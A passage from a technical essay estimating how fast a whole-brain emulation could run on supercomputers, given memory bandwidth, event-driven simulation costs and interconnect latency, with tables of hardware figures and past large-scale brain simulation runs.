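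El Capitan's benchmark results differ far more. The test that decides the TOP500 ranking solves a dense system of equations, in which each number is used in many calculations. El Capitan reached 1.8 × 10^18 operations per second on it, according to TOP500's *November 2025* (2025). Another benchmark, HPCG, solves sparse equations, whose coefficients are mostly zero and which offer little chance to reuse data. El Capitan reached 1.7 × 10^16 operations per second on that test, less than 1% of its speed on the dense equations. Delivering a spike takes one addition for every 16 bytes moved, so it resembles the sparse case much more than the dense one.

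AI developers had different needs from Moravec's customers, who would have stopped buying such unbalanced machines. Gholami and colleagues report that the computation used to train the largest models grew 750-fold every two years between 2018 and 2022, and that chip designers responded by maximising peak arithmetic speed, often removing caches to make room. Training benefits from this because it reuses data heavily. On work that reuses data less, ordinary processors with large caches can run closer to their peak speed, but that peak is about a tenth of an AI chip's. Gholami and colleagues suggest a compromise, with less arithmetic capacity than an AI chip but better caches and more DRAM.

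Such rebalancing has not removed the problem. *AI+HW 2035* (2026), a roadmap for AI hardware, still calls the memory wall "a perennial challenge". It recommends stacking memory and processors in three dimensions and keeping the fastest memory closest to the arithmetic units, with cheaper, slower memory farther away.

### How often a computer can read everything it holds

Moravec described the time constant as roughly the time a computer takes to run once through its memory. This is true only if the processor can read about one byte in the time it takes to do one operation.

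The first Earth Simulator did better than that. Each node held 16 gigabytes and could read 256 gigabytes per second, so reading all of its memory once took a sixteenth of a second, about a quarter of its time constant. On the third version, this took a quarter of a second, the same as its time constant. On El Capitan, it takes about 0.024 seconds, which is 11 times its time constant. An estimate of how quickly El Capitan reads its memory based on Moravec's ratio would therefore be off by a factor of 11, or about 70 if it counted 16-bit operations.

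The memory pass rate, the number of these runs per second, has therefore changed much less than the time constant. Between the first Earth Simulator and El Capitan, operations per byte stored rose more than a hundredfold, while the pass rate rose from 16 to about 41. An emulation that had to read every synapse at every step would benefit only from the increase in the pass rate.

Pass rates differ enormously between kinds of memory, however.

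| Memory | Capacity | Bandwidth | Passes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disk storage planned for LineShine | 650,000 terabytes | 10 terabytes/s | 0.000015 |
| Ordinary DRAM, one LineShine processor | 256 gigabytes | about 250 gigabytes/s | 1 |
| Ordinary DRAM, one node of the third Earth Simulator | 64 gigabytes | 256 gigabytes/s | 4 |
| HBM, AMD MI300A | 128 gigabytes | 5.3 terabytes/s | 41 |
| HBM, Nvidia H100 | 80 gigabytes | 3.35 terabytes/s | 42 |
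| HBM, one LineShine processor | 32 gigabytes | about 4 terabytes/s | 125 |
| On-chip SRAM, the MI300A's largest cache | 256 megabytes | 17.2 terabytes/s | 67,000 |
| On-chip SRAM, eight smaller caches of the same design | 32 megabytes | 34.4 terabytes/s | 1,100,000 |

All but one of these bandwidths are theoretical maximums, and real programs get less. The exception is the DRAM in LineShine, for which the table uses a measured speed.

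The disk figures, from Wccftech's *China’s LineShine Supercomputer To Hit 2 ExaFlops With 47,000 CPUs*, are the least certain because reports differ on whether all 650,000 terabytes belong to this machine. If they do, reading everything once would take 18 hours. With half the storage and the same bandwidth, it would still take nine, so the uncertainty hardly affects the comparison with DRAM.

Faster chips do not necessarily have higher pass rates. The MI300A has nearly 60% more bandwidth than the H100, but it also has 60% more memory, so their pass rates are almost equal. If capacity grows faster than bandwidth, the pass rate falls. Gholami and colleagues found that the memory of a single graphics processor doubled every two years, while DRAM bandwidth grew 1.6-fold. Together, these trends would cut the pass rate by a fifth every two years and by about two thirds in a decade. The actual decline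 may be less steep, because the two trends cover different hardware, and a change in memory technology can reverse it, as HBM did.

A designer can also raise the pass rate by installing less memory. LineShine's processors have less HBM bandwidth than the MI300A but only a quarter of its HBM capacity, so they can read all their HBM three times as often. Large programs do not fit in that HBM, so each processor also has 256 gigabytes of ordinary DRAM (Dongarra 2026). The DRAM would limit a program that had to read all 288 gigabytes to about one pass per second. The program would run much faster if the data it needed most often were kept in the HBM, but this is only possible if it reliably uses some data more often than the rest.

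SRAM would raise the pass rate by a factor of a thousand or more, and some brain-like chips use it for that reason. But holding the 8,000 terabytes of Sandberg and Bostrom's spiking network in SRAM would take the largest cache on each of 31 million MI300As, nearly 700 times as many chips as El Capitan has.

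## How fast could an emulation run if memory bandwidth were the only limit?

Suppose that arithmetic cost nothing, that messages between machines arrived instantly, and that an emulation only ever waited for its own memory. Its speed would then depend on how many times it had to go through its stored data for each biological second, and how many times a second the hardware could do so:

slowdown factor ≥ passes needed per biological second ÷ passes the hardware makes per second

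A real emulation would also wait for arithmetic and messages, so this gives the smallest slowdown possible on a given kind of memory.

### Why the size of the brain cancels out

Say the emulation takes up D bytes and needs P passes per biological second. It then has to move P × D bytes for each of those seconds. Each machine holds C bytes and reads B bytes per second. If every machine's memory is full, the emulation occupies D/C machines, which together read (D/C) × B bytes per second. Dividing the first quantity by the second gives:

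slowdown ≥ (P × D) ÷ ((D/C) × B) = P ÷ (B/C)

D and the number of machines cancel out, so the maximum speed depends only on P and the memory pass rate B/C, which is about 42 per second for Nvidia's H100.

The 8,000-terabyte spiking network that Sandberg and Bostrom describe would fill the memory of 100,000 H100s. Together these GPUs read 335,000 terabytes per second, so they could read the whole network once in 0.024 seconds. A brain a thousandth of the size would fill 100 H100s, which would also take 0.024 seconds to read it. An emulated mouse would therefore be far cheaper than an emulated human, but it would run no faster if both filled their machines' memory.

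This assumes that the work is spread evenly. If one machine holds the busiest neurons, the others have to wait for it, and the slowdown is worse than the formula predicts.

### Reading everything at every step

A fully time-driven simulation updates every synapse at every step, so P is the number of steps in a biological second. With steps of 0.1 milliseconds, P is 10,000. At 42 passes per second, 10,000 passes take 238 seconds, so the emulation runs about 240 times slower than a biological brain and takes about ten days to simulate an hour of thought. With steps of one millisecond, P is 1,000, so the emulation runs about 24 times slower and takes about a day to simulate the same hour.

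One pass per step is a fair estimate even though the program has to write as well as read. If no spike has arrived at a synapse, the program can skip the four bytes that describe the connection and only read and write back the four that hold its changing state. This moves eight bytes in total, the same as reading all eight once.

The right time step depends on the biology being modeled. Sandberg and Bostrom think an emulation probably needs a resolution finer than 0.4 to 1.4 milliseconds to capture the timing of spikes. Ion channels open in about 0.1 milliseconds, and a model of individual channels and enzymes might need steps 10 to 1,000 times shorter still. On H100s, bandwidth alone would make such a model run 2,400 to 240,000 times slower than a biological brain.

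Run time in existing simulators depends on the time step in the same way. *Efficient parameter calibration and real-time simulation of large-scale spiking neural networks* reports that run time was proportional to the number of steps on all the hardware tested. SpiNNaker, a computer designed for simulating neurons in real time, typically updates each neuron once per millisecond of clock time. At that rate, a model that needs an update every 0.1 milliseconds of biological time runs ten times slower than real time, as *Performance Comparison of the Digital Neuromorphic Hardware SpiNNaker* explains.

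The table applies the bound to some of the memories whose pass rates the previous section worked out.

| Memory, filled completely | Passes per second | Slowdown, 0.1 ms steps | Slowdown, 1 ms steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100, HBM | 42 | 240 | 24 |
| AMD MI300A, HBM | 41 | 240 | 24 |
| LineShine processor, HBM only | 125 | 80 | 8 |
| LineShine processor, HBM and DRAM | about 1 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
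| AMD MI300A, largest cache | 67,000 | 0.15 | 0.015 |

LineShine, the newest machine here, looks three times as fast as the H100 if a program stays within its HBM. The spiking network would need the HBM of 250,000 such processors, and LineShine has 45,360. The network would fit in the HBM and DRAM together, with the DRAM a little over half full. A pass through that DRAM would take about 0.58 seconds, so the emulation would run 5,800 times slower than real time with the shorter time step.

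### Reading only what a spike touches

An event-driven program processes a synapse only when a spike reaches it. At an average of one spike per second, it uses each synapse's entry about once per biological second, so P is about 1. An H100 makes 42 passes per second, so bandwidth alone would let the emulation run 42 times faster than the biological brain. The change of method raises the bound 10,000-fold for the same memory and the same brain.

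Much of that gain disappears in practice because processors fetch memory in fixed blocks, called cache lines, typically of 64 bytes. A time-driven program uses the whole block, since it works through memory in order. Spikes arrive at synapses in no predictable order, so an event-driven program may fetch 64 bytes to use an eight-byte entry. It may then have to fetch another 64 to update the target neuron's running total, and write those 64 back. Moving 192 bytes for an eight-byte synapse is equivalent to 24 passes, so the emulation runs only 1.75 times faster than life.

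A program can avoid some of this waste by storing all of a neuron's outgoing synapses together and reading them in one stretch. That works well on a single machine, but if a neuron's 10,000 synapses are scattered over 100,000 machines, most of the machines involved hold only one of them, so there is nothing to read together. Keeping the running totals in cache helps more. If they all fit, only the first 64-byte fetch remains, which is equivalent to eight passes and allows about five times the speed of life.

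Neurons add traffic too, because most programs still update them at every step. Suppose each update moves 100 bytes. At 10,000 steps per second, this comes to a megabyte per neuron, while the neuron's 10,000 synapses take up only 80 kilobytes. Neuron updates therefore add the equivalent of 12.5 passes. With the 24 passes for badly scattered synapses, the total is 36.5, and the emulation runs only slightly faster than real time. If neurons fired twice a second instead of once, it would run about 1.4 times slower than real time.

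Measurements suggest that these penalties are about the right size. *Telling neuronal apples from oranges* (Cremonesi and Schürmann, 2019) analysed three kinds of brain model on an 18-core Intel processor that reads 105 gigabytes per second. With all its cores busy, the processor delivered a spike to a simple synapse every 2.8 clock cycles. At 2.3 billion cycles per second, it could have moved at most 128 bytes in that time, or two cache lines.

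The same tests show that spike delivery can hide most of DRAM's latency by keeping several requests in progress. A single core took 38 cycles per delivered spike, far fewer than one DRAM access takes.

The outcome is worse on LineShine. A sensible program would keep the neurons and running totals in the HBM and most of the synapses in the DRAM. Each synapse in the DRAM would still require a 64-byte fetch, so an event-driven emulation would run nearly five times slower than real time, far short of the 5,800 figure.

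### What it costs to work by events

The formula used earlier for the cost of the efficient spiking network comes from a 2007 review by Romain Brette and colleagues. Sandberg and Bostrom quote it alongside a second formula, for a program that works purely by events:

event-driven cost = (c_U + c_S + c_Q) × F × N × p

As before, c_U is the computation needed to update a neuron, and F × N × p is the number of spikes delivered to synapses per biological second. The term c_Q is the computation needed to add a spike to a queue of future events and remove it. Sandberg and Bostrom do not define c_S, but it is presumably the computation needed to work out when a neuron will next fire.

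The earlier program, which Sandberg and Bostrom call time-driven, is a hybrid that updates neurons at fixed time steps and synapses only when a spike arrives. The purely event-driven program also waits for a spike before updating a neuron. A neuron with 10,000 synapses, each receiving one spike per second, gets a spike every 0.1 milliseconds on average, so the program has to update it as often as a clock with 0.1-millisecond steps would, and has to manage the queue as well. Sandberg and Bostrom conclude that the two methods are about equally fast. Nearly all of the saving in memory traffic comes from leaving idle synapses alone, which the hybrid already does.

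To skip time, a program also needs a formula for how a neuron's state changes between events. Integrate-and-fire neurons have one, so the program can jump straight to the next spike. According to *FNS allows efficient event-driven spiking neural network simulations*, an explicit solution is hard to find for more realistic neurons, and researchers have designed special neuron models to get round this.

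### Synapses that never rest

The event-driven bound holds only if synapses change predictably between spikes, and in many realistic models they do not. When a spike opens channels at a conductance synapse, the current depends on the receiving cell's voltage, which other inputs constantly change. Sandberg and Bostrom note that in realistic models voltage, calcium and conductance often affect one another at the synapse, which makes it hard to separate the equations for learning from those for firing. Gap junctions are a more extreme case because they connect two cells electrically and pass current whether or not either cell fires. They seem to be fairly rare in mammals, though the retina and some parts of the brainstem have them.

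Even a small amount of continuous change undoes most of the saving. Suppose that seven of a synapse's eight bytes can wait for the next spike, but the program has to read and rewrite the eighth every 0.1 milliseconds. The program then moves 20,000 bytes per synapse per biological second, equivalent to 2,500 full passes through memory, and the emulation runs 60 times slower than real time on H100s.

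Slow changes, by contrast, add little memory traffic. Gene expression, which some long-term learning requires, takes minutes to hours. Reading and rewriting every synapse once per biological second to track it would add only two passes through the synapse data in that second.

Learning that depends on spikes falls in between. An emulation needs learning. Sandberg and Bostrom expect that without any synaptic change it would be severely confused and unable to form new memories. In one well-studied form of plasticity, a synapse strengthens or weakens according to whether the sending or the receiving neuron fired first, with a precision of under five milliseconds. The program then has to visit the synapse when either neuron fires and write the new strength back each time. If every visit moves a whole cache line in and out, and the running totals and neuron updates move as much data as before,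 the total is about 60 passes. The emulation then runs 1.4 times slower than life, whereas the same network without learning ran slightly faster than life. A program can often avoid the second visit by recording when the receiving neuron fired and updating the synapse at the sender's next spike.

So spike-triggered learning lowers the maximum speed by less than a factor of two here, while fast continuous change lowers it by a factor of 50 or more. The main biological factor in the bandwidth bound is how much of a synapse's state changes quickly and unpredictably when no spike is arriving.

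### The bound applied to three real models

Cremonesi and Schürmann's analysis lets us estimate P for three models that neuroscientists use. The simplest is a random network of integrate-and-fire point neurons, in which each spike adds a fixed pulse of current. The second also has point neurons, but with conductance synapses. The third is a reconstruction of a small piece of rat cortex, with conductance synapses and fully branched neurons, which are a kind of compartment model.

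Cremonesi and Schürmann list the memory traffic and storage that each model needs. The traffic is in kilobytes per biological millisecond, so it must be multiplied by 1,000 before the two can be compared. The figures must also be per neuron, because at 8 megabytes per second for each simple neuron, the Intel processor's 105 gigabytes per second would support about 13,000 neurons in real time, which is close to the roughly 10,000 that Cremonesi and Schürmann give. The last two columns below are calculated from their figures.

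| Model | Traffic per biological second | Storage | Passes needed | Slowdown on H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point neurons, simple synapses | 8 megabytes | 4.5 megabytes | 1.8 | 0.04 |
| Point neurons, conductance synapses | 130 megabytes | 1 megabyte | 130 | 3 |
| Detailed neurons, conductance synapses | 59,000 megabytes | 39 megabytes | 1,500 | 36 |

The first result is close to the ideal event-driven case. The other two are far above it, as expected when synapses need updating at every step.

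But the storage figures look too high. A neuron with 10,000 synapses of eight bytes each needs 80 kilobytes, while the table allows 4,500 kilobytes. The two researchers later cut their storage estimates to 270 kilobytes, 10 kilobytes and 2.9 megabytes, and reduced the traffic for the first and third models. The later figures imply about 4, 13,000 and 11,000 passes. On H100s, the simple model would still run about ten times faster than life, but the second and third would run about 300 and 250 times slower than life.

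Those higher numbers are more believable, since a program that rereads most of its data every 0.1 milliseconds should need around 10,000 passes. The middle model changes most because it stores so little. It routes all of a neuron's connections through 36 shared synaptic processes, and the program goes through nearly all of that data at every step. An emulation would also have to store the strength of each connection, which would lower the number of passes without reducing the traffic.

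A detailed emulation written like today's simulators could be limited by memory bandwidth as well as arithmetic. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates for compartment models imply about 100 operations for every byte read, which suggests that arithmetic would be the main limit. But Cremonesi and Schürmann later counted only about one operation for every four bytes moved in the detailed model. They found that memory bandwidth accounted for about 60% of its running time, even after the software had reduced memory traffic.

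None of the three models includes long-term learning, so an emulation's traffic would be higher.

### Ways round the bound

The simplest remedy is to leave most of the memory empty. If the data is spread over ten times as many machines, filling only a tenth of each one's memory, each pass takes a tenth of the time. Running the fully time-driven spiking network in real time with 0.1-millisecond steps would take 24 million H100s, each holding about a third of a gigabyte, instead of 100,000. With one-millisecond steps it would take 2.4 million. Cost and the interconnect limit how far the data can be spread.

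Spreading the data thinly also helps because a small enough share will fit in cache. Cremonesi and Schürmann estimated that the simple model would run 2.5 times faster if all its data fitted in the processor's outermost cache, and 34 times faster if it fitted in the innermost. For the detailed model, the estimated speedups were only 1.8 and 2.4 times, because arithmetic soon became the limit.

A program can also use its cache better without extra machines. Simulators advance one neuron through several steps before moving to the next, because if they advanced every neuron by one step at a time, the cache would discard each neuron's data before the program returned to it. They can keep advancing a neuron until a spike from another neuron might arrive. This takes at least the minimum delay, which is the shortest travel time of any spike in the network. With a minimum delay of one millisecond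 and steps of 0.1 milliseconds, the program reads each neuron and its synapses from memory once every ten steps. The time-driven slowdown on H100s then falls from 240 to 24, if the cache can hold a neuron's data for long enough.

The actual gains were smaller in Cremonesi and Schürmann's analysis. The technique roughly doubled the speed of the detailed model, which takes four steps per minimum delay, and tripled that of the simple one. It did not speed up the middle model, whose minimum delay is a single step. It also doesn't speed up spike delivery, because a synapse that has just received a spike will probably not receive another for about a second.

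Using fewer bits per synapse speeds up the emulation only if engineers keep all the machines and leave the freed memory empty. If they halve the size of each entry and then use half as many machines, the emulation costs less, but every machine's memory is still full and a pass takes as long as before. Even with all the machines, an event-driven program may gain little, because fetching a four-byte entry from a random address still moves a whole cache line.

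Merging synapses can save more. If several synapses on a point neuron respond to spikes with the same time course, the program can add their effects and update a single total. This is why the middle model needs only 36 synaptic processes per neuron. Synapses on different branches of a detailed neuron are harder to merge, and any synapse that learns still needs its own stored strength.

The most drastic option is not to store the connections at all. In 2005 Eugene Izhikevich simulated 100 billion neurons and 10^15 synapses on a cluster of only 27 processors. Storing the synapses at eight bytes each would have required about 300 terabytes of memory per processor. His program instead regenerated the connections whenever it needed them. According to Sandberg and Bostrom, simulating one second of brain activity took 50 days, more than four million times slower than real time.

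Regenerating connections replaces memory traffic with arithmetic, which can help when a processor has spare arithmetic capacity. Results on graphics processors are mixed. An earlier study by Knight and Nowotny found that regenerating connections was at least as fast as storing them in a network where each neuron connected to a tenth of the others. *Efficient parameter calibration* found that storing them was considerably faster when each neuron connected to about 31% of the others. With the best method, one high-end graphics processor ran 100,000 neurons and 3.1 billion synapses faster than real time.

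This works only when a short rule produces the wiring. Izhikevich's network could be regenerated because its connections came from such a rule rather than from measurements. A particular person's connections result from that person's development and experience, and no known short rule would reproduce them. The program would also have to store every change in connection strength that came from learning. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that brains may contain enough repeated wiring patterns to make scans easier to interpret. If so, an emulation might regenerate the common patterns and store only the exceptions, but they warn that the exceptions may be especially important to what distinguishes one person from another.

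## Can more machines buy more speed?

An engineer can use extra machines in two ways. Weak scaling fills each machine's memory to model a larger brain. A faster emulation depends on strong scaling, which keeps the brain the same size and gives each machine a smaller share of it, in the hope of finishing sooner.

Weak scaling, which means adding machines to simulate a larger network, already works well. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator of the same name that runs on the LineShine supercomputer. The team increased the number of nodes (machines with two processors each) from 144 to 18,432 and enlarged the network in proportion, up to 86 billion point neurons and 100 trillion synapses. The main phase of the run took only about 10% longer, so the extra machines allowed a larger network but did not make it run faster.

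### Spreading a brain more thinly

Each new machine adds memory bandwidth, so spreading a brain over ten times as many machines raises the bandwidth bound tenfold.

Adding machines increases speed more than proportionally if each machine's share of the model then fits in cache. Cremonesi and Schürmann estimated that fitting in cache would make their simple point-neuron model run 2.5 times faster, so ten times as many processors would run it 25 times faster. For point neurons with conductance synapses, the cache speedup is 4.7-fold.

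An emulation of a human brain is far from fitting in cache. At 25 megabytes of outermost cache per processor, the 8,000-terabyte spiking network would need 320 million processors. The neurons alone, at 100 bytes each, would fit in the caches of about 340,000, so part of the gain would come with far fewer processors.

### Predictions for up to 10,000 processes

More machines also have to exchange more messages. Cremonesi and Schürmann predicted how their three models would scale to 10,000 processes, where a process is a copy of the program that handles its own share of the neurons. They assumed 18-core Intel processors joined by InfiniBand EDR, a fast commercial network. All the processes compute one minimum delay of biological time, stop to exchange spikes, then continue.

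Memory bandwidth is the main limit for the two point-neuron models on small clusters, while network latency is the main limit for all three models on large ones. Network bandwidth is not the main limit at any cluster size considered. For a brain model of fixed size, adding processes speeds up the simulation at first, then helps less and less, and can eventually slow it down.

Large clusters also narrow the speed gap between models, because all of them wait for the same exchange. A large network of simple neurons runs about 10,000 times faster than one of detailed neurons on ten processes, but only about 100 times faster on the largest clusters.

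The slowing follows from how the processes exchange spikes. Cremonesi and Schürmann assume that they form a ring and pass spikes from neighbour to neighbour until every process has received every spike. With their measured constants, the time for one exchange is:

exchange time = (P − 1) × 1.8 microseconds + m × (P − 1)/P × 0.23 nanoseconds

Here P is the number of processes and m is the total message size in bytes. The first term is latency, which grows with every added process even if no neuron fires. The second is the time to move the data, which barely depends on P. For larger messages, the constants rise to 2.4 microseconds and 0.42 nanoseconds.

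Suppose a small network needs 10 seconds of computing per biological second on one process, and has a minimum delay of one millisecond. Dividing the work among P processes cuts the computing time to 10/P seconds, but the 1,000 exchanges per biological second take about 0.0018 × P seconds. The total is smallest with about 75 processes, which simulate a biological second in 0.27 seconds. With 1,000 processes, it takes 1.8 seconds. A network with 100 times as much work would run fastest on ten times as many processes, but would take ten times as long as the small one.

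Cremonesi and Schürmann checked the exchange formula against measurements on only 4 and 32 nodes, so the results for thousands of processes are extrapolations. Those results also depend on the ring method of exchange, and other methods scale better.

### Runs that slowed down

Measured runs slow down when they use too many machines. Simula, Pastorelli and colleagues (2018), in *Real-time cortical simulations*, simulated ten seconds of activity in 20,480 neurons. This took 31.5 seconds on 4 processes and 9.15 seconds on 32, slightly faster than real time. On 256 processes it took 237 seconds, 92% of it spent on communication.

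The program exchanged spikes once per biological millisecond, 10,000 times in all. Each exchange on 256 processes took about 22 milliseconds. With 64 times as many neurons on the same number of processes, it took about 27 milliseconds. The time hardly changed even though there were many more spikes to send, which suggests that the limit was latency rather than bandwidth. The ring formula predicts only about half a millisecond of latency for 256 processes, but in this program each process sent a separate message to every other process, about 65,000 messages per exchange.

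The problem persists on newer hardware. Feng, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *OACM*, simulated 1.5 seconds of activity in a marmoset model with 9.7 million neurons and 37 billion synapses. With NEST, a widely used simulator, the run took 72 seconds on 58 nodes and 295 seconds, about four times as long, on 174 nodes.

Faster processors do not speed up communication between nodes. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (2025) identifies this communication as the main bottleneck for large networks of point neurons, whether the nodes use graphics processors or ordinary ones. Better software for the work within each node can make communication a larger share of the run time. In *Continuous benchmarking* (2026), a newer version of NEST ran a model of the macaque visual cortex 37% faster than an older one, mostly because it delivered spikes within nodes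 faster. That left communication as the larger obstacle when nodes were added.

### The latency ceiling

The exchange of spikes limits an emulation's speed however fast its processors and memory are. Because the processes need one another's spikes after every minimum delay, each exchange allows the emulation to advance by at most that much biological time:

slowdown factor ≥ time for one exchange ÷ minimum delay

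The table applies this to several exchange times, counting only latency for the calculated ones.

| Exchange | Time | Smallest slowdown, 1 ms delay | Smallest slowdown, 0.1 ms delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message over one hop on LineShine, measured | 1.07 microseconds | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 processes, doubling method, calculated | 25 microseconds | 0.025 | 0.25 |
| 32 processes in a ring, calculated | 56 microseconds | 0.06 | 0.6 |
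| 32 processes, Simula and colleagues | 0.21 milliseconds | 0.2 | 2 |
| 10,000 processes in a ring, calculated | 18 milliseconds | 18 | 180 |
| 256 processes, Simula and colleagues | 22 milliseconds | 22 | 220 |

In the doubling method, each process exchanges all the data it has collected with a new partner in every round, so the number of processes whose data it holds doubles each time. Fourteen rounds are enough for 10,000 processes. The ring needs about 700 times as many, so the ceiling on speed depends heavily on software.

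With a good method, latency would limit 10,000 processes to running an emulation 40 times faster than life if the minimum delay were one millisecond, or four times faster if it were 0.1 milliseconds. The first row gives a higher limit because it allows for only a single message: about 930 times faster than life with a one-millisecond delay.

Distance sets a limit that software cannot change. Light takes about half a microsecond to travel through 100 metres of optical fibre, so a computer the size of a large hall cannot have much less latency than LineShine. To run a million times faster than life with a one-millisecond delay, an emulation would have to finish each exchange in a nanosecond. Light travels only 30 centimetres in that time, so the whole computer would have to be smaller than that.

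### Waiting less often

The ceiling assumes that every process waits until it is certain to have all the spikes it needs. OACM, a method by Feng, Zeng and colleagues, lets processes run ahead for 20 steps at a time. If a spike arrives late, the program returns the affected neuron to a saved earlier state, recalculates it and cancels any spikes it should not have sent. This saves time because most neurons are silent at any given moment. Running ahead for longer brought little benefit because the program had to redo more work.

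On 174 nodes, OACM finished the marmoset run in 13 seconds, nearly 23 times faster than NEST. It also kept getting faster as the researchers added nodes, but tripling the number of nodes made it only 1.4 times faster.

CerebroSim instead uses the longer time that most spikes have to travel. In its whole-brain network, the shortest delay is one step but the average is 76. The program sends urgent spikes first and uses the remaining time to send others early, while the processors are still computing.

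This makes strong scaling possible at human scale. Quadrupling the nodes from 4,608 to 18,432 made the whole-brain network run about 3.8 times faster. A network half that size ran 3.7 times faster when the nodes increased from 2,304 to 9,216. Doubling the nodes again made it only another 1.5 times faster, because the processors had too little computing left to do while the messages travelled.

The shortfall in speedup evidently depends on the number of nodes as well as on how few neurons each node holds. A quarter-size network on 9,216 nodes achieved 90% of the ideal speedup, while the half-size network on 18,432 nodes, with the same number of neurons per node, achieved 71%.

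### When network bandwidth matters

Not everyone agrees that latency is the main problem. Zanichelli and colleagues name interconnect bandwidth as one of the two main hardware bottlenecks at mammalian scale. Lu, Zeng and colleagues at Fudan University ran the human-sized network that Schons describes. In *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), they say that their limits were memory size, memory bandwidth and communication bandwidth, rather than computation.

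Their own measurements suggest that the links were not full on average. Data moved between nodes at 0.79 gigabytes per second when neurons fired at an average of 7 spikes per second, and at 1.38 gigabytes per second when they fired at 30. Each node's link could carry 25 gigabytes per second, so even if all four of a node's processors sent at these rates at once, they would have used 13% to 22% of its capacity. The transfer rate also rose with the firing rate, which could not have happened if the links had already been full at the lower rate.

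Small messages are one likely reason. In CerebroSim the average message is 357 bytes, while links typically need messages of several kilobytes to approach their full speed. Feng and colleagues calculate that messages of this size would use only about 4% of a link's bandwidth unless the program combined them. Uneven traffic is another likely reason. In the Fudan model, the busiest cube of tissue has 35 times as many outgoing connections as the least busy, so some links can be congested while others are nearly idle.

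Differences in hardware also help explain the disagreement. The four graphics processors in each of Lu and colleagues' nodes can together read 4 terabytes per second from memory, 160 times what the node's link can carry. For Cremonesi and Schürmann's Intel processors, the ratio is about 25, based on the network speed in their formula. Lu and colleagues' nodes therefore spend less time on local work relative to communication.

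The size of the brain matters even more. Suppose 10,000 processes exchange spikes in a ring every millisecond, with each neuron firing once a second and each spike taking 12 bytes. The formula for larger messages gives a total latency of 24 seconds per biological second, however many neurons there are. Moving the data adds half a second for 100 million neurons, the largest fixed-size network that Cremonesi and Schürmann plotted, and about 430 seconds for 86 billion. Above around 5 billion neurons, bandwidth slows the simulation more than latency does.

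The two views are compatible because latency dominates in the networks that Cremonesi and Schürmann analysed, while bandwidth would dominate if every process in a human-scale emulation received every spike.

Sending spikes only where they are needed would help, but not enough if the wiring were random. If each neuron's 10,000 synapses were scattered over 100,000 H100s, each spike would have to reach about 9,500 of them, and each machine would send 98 gigabytes per biological second. A link like those in Lu and colleagues' cluster would need four seconds to carry that much. A LineShine node, with eight times the network bandwidth, would need half a second.

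### How much of the brain does each machine need to hear from?

The pessimistic view is that emulation is mostly communication, with comparatively little arithmetic. Neurons have thousands of connections, and a short chain of synapses links almost any two of them, so each machine might need data from most of the brain at every step.

Suppose that running in real time takes 10 units of arithmetic and 1 unit of data per second, and that each machine can handle 10 units of each per second. Two machines have enough arithmetic to run at twice the speed, but each must receive all the data in half the time, or 2 units of data per second. With ten machines, each receives 10 units per second, the most it can handle, so an eleventh adds no speed. If the machines also share a network that can carry only 10 units per second in total, adding machines stops increasing the speed after three.

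The optimistic reply is that signals in a brain travel slowly through space. An engineer could divide the brain into small cubes and give each cube to one machine. Everything that enters a cube has to cross one of its faces, so each machine would need to communicate only with the six that hold the neighbouring cubes.

Halving a cube's width cuts its volume to an eighth but its surface only to a quarter. If eight times as many machines run the brain eight times as fast, each does the same amount of arithmetic per second as before but handles twice as much traffic. Communication would still overtake arithmetic eventually, but much later than in the pessimistic case, where each machine would handle eight times as much traffic.

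Local exchange would also ease the latency problem, because each machine has six neighbours however many machines there are. Dividing a brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres among 100,000 machines gives cubes about 2.3 millimetres wide. A spike travelling at 10 metres per second takes 230 microseconds to cross one, while a message takes about one microsecond per hop on LineShine. Machines could therefore pass a spike from cube to cube about 200 times faster than that nerve fibre does, and about 20 times faster than a fibre conducting at 100 metres per second. Delays between neurons on either side of a boundary may be much shorter, but only the two machines sharing that boundary would have to keep up with them.

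The pessimistic view assumes that a neuron's targets could be anywhere and that each machine holding any of them needs its own copy of the spike. The optimistic view assumes that the program follows each fibre's route. Each machine would then also have to forward spikes that only pass through its cube, and the long fibres beneath the cortex would create a lot of this traffic.

Brain scans suggest that real wiring is somewhere in between. Lu and colleagues' model divides the brain into cubes 3 millimetres wide, and about five sevenths of the connections in the cortex stay within a cube. A cortical cube connects to 170 others on average, so some of the other connections must reach beyond its neighbours. Similarly, each process in CerebroSim sends spikes to about 19,000 others, or 6% of the total. These figures are rough because such scans cannot trace individual fibres.

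Lu and colleagues also tested how much the wiring affects speed by building an artificial network in which each cube connected only to two neighbours. It had the same numbers of neurons, synapses per neuron and processors as their brain model. It ran much faster, but it did not have the structure of a brain.

Software can reduce the number of partners without changing the wiring. OACM arranges its processes in a grid, and each sends messages only along its own row or column. Any message can reach its destination in two hops, and on 174 nodes each process has about 51 partners instead of 695. CerebroSim uses a similar scheme, usually with three dimensions, and combines messages going the same way. This made the whole program 59% to 262% faster than standard methods in which every process receives every spike.

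Engineers can also choose which neurons share a processor. When Lu and colleagues grouped strongly connected neurons on the same processor, their model ran faster than when they assigned neurons in order. In an emulation of a particular person, that person's brain would fix the wiring, but engineers could still improve how neurons are assigned to processors.

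## How fast do the largest brain simulations run?

Among simulations with as many neurons as a human brain, the fastest with a published speed took 65 seconds to simulate one second of brain activity. Small networks have run faster than real time, but one network of 1.6 billion neurons ran about 12,000 times slower than real time. The table lists the main runs on conventional computers, with a dash where no figure is available.

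| Year | Computer and model | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Timestep | Spikes per second | Slowdown factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | IBM Blue Gene/L, mouse-scale cortex | 8 million | 50 billion | Point | 1 ms | 1 | 10 |
| 2007 | IBM Blue Gene/L, rat-scale cortex | 58 million | 461 billion | Point | 1 ms | 7.2 | 65 |
| 2009 | IBM, 147,456 processors, cat-scale cortex | 1.6 billion | 8.9 trillion | Point | 0.1 ms | 19 | about 12,000 |
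| 2012 | IBM Blue Gene/Q, Compass | 65 billion | 16 trillion | Point | 1 ms | 8.1 | 388 |
| 2014 | K computer, random network | 1.9 billion | 11 trillion | Point | 0.1 ms | – | 2,482 |
| 2019 | K computer, sheet of cortex | 6 billion | 24.5 trillion | Point | 0.1 ms | 4 | 322 or 350 |
| 2020 | K computer, human-scale cerebellum | 68 billion | – | Point | 0.1 ms | – | 416 |
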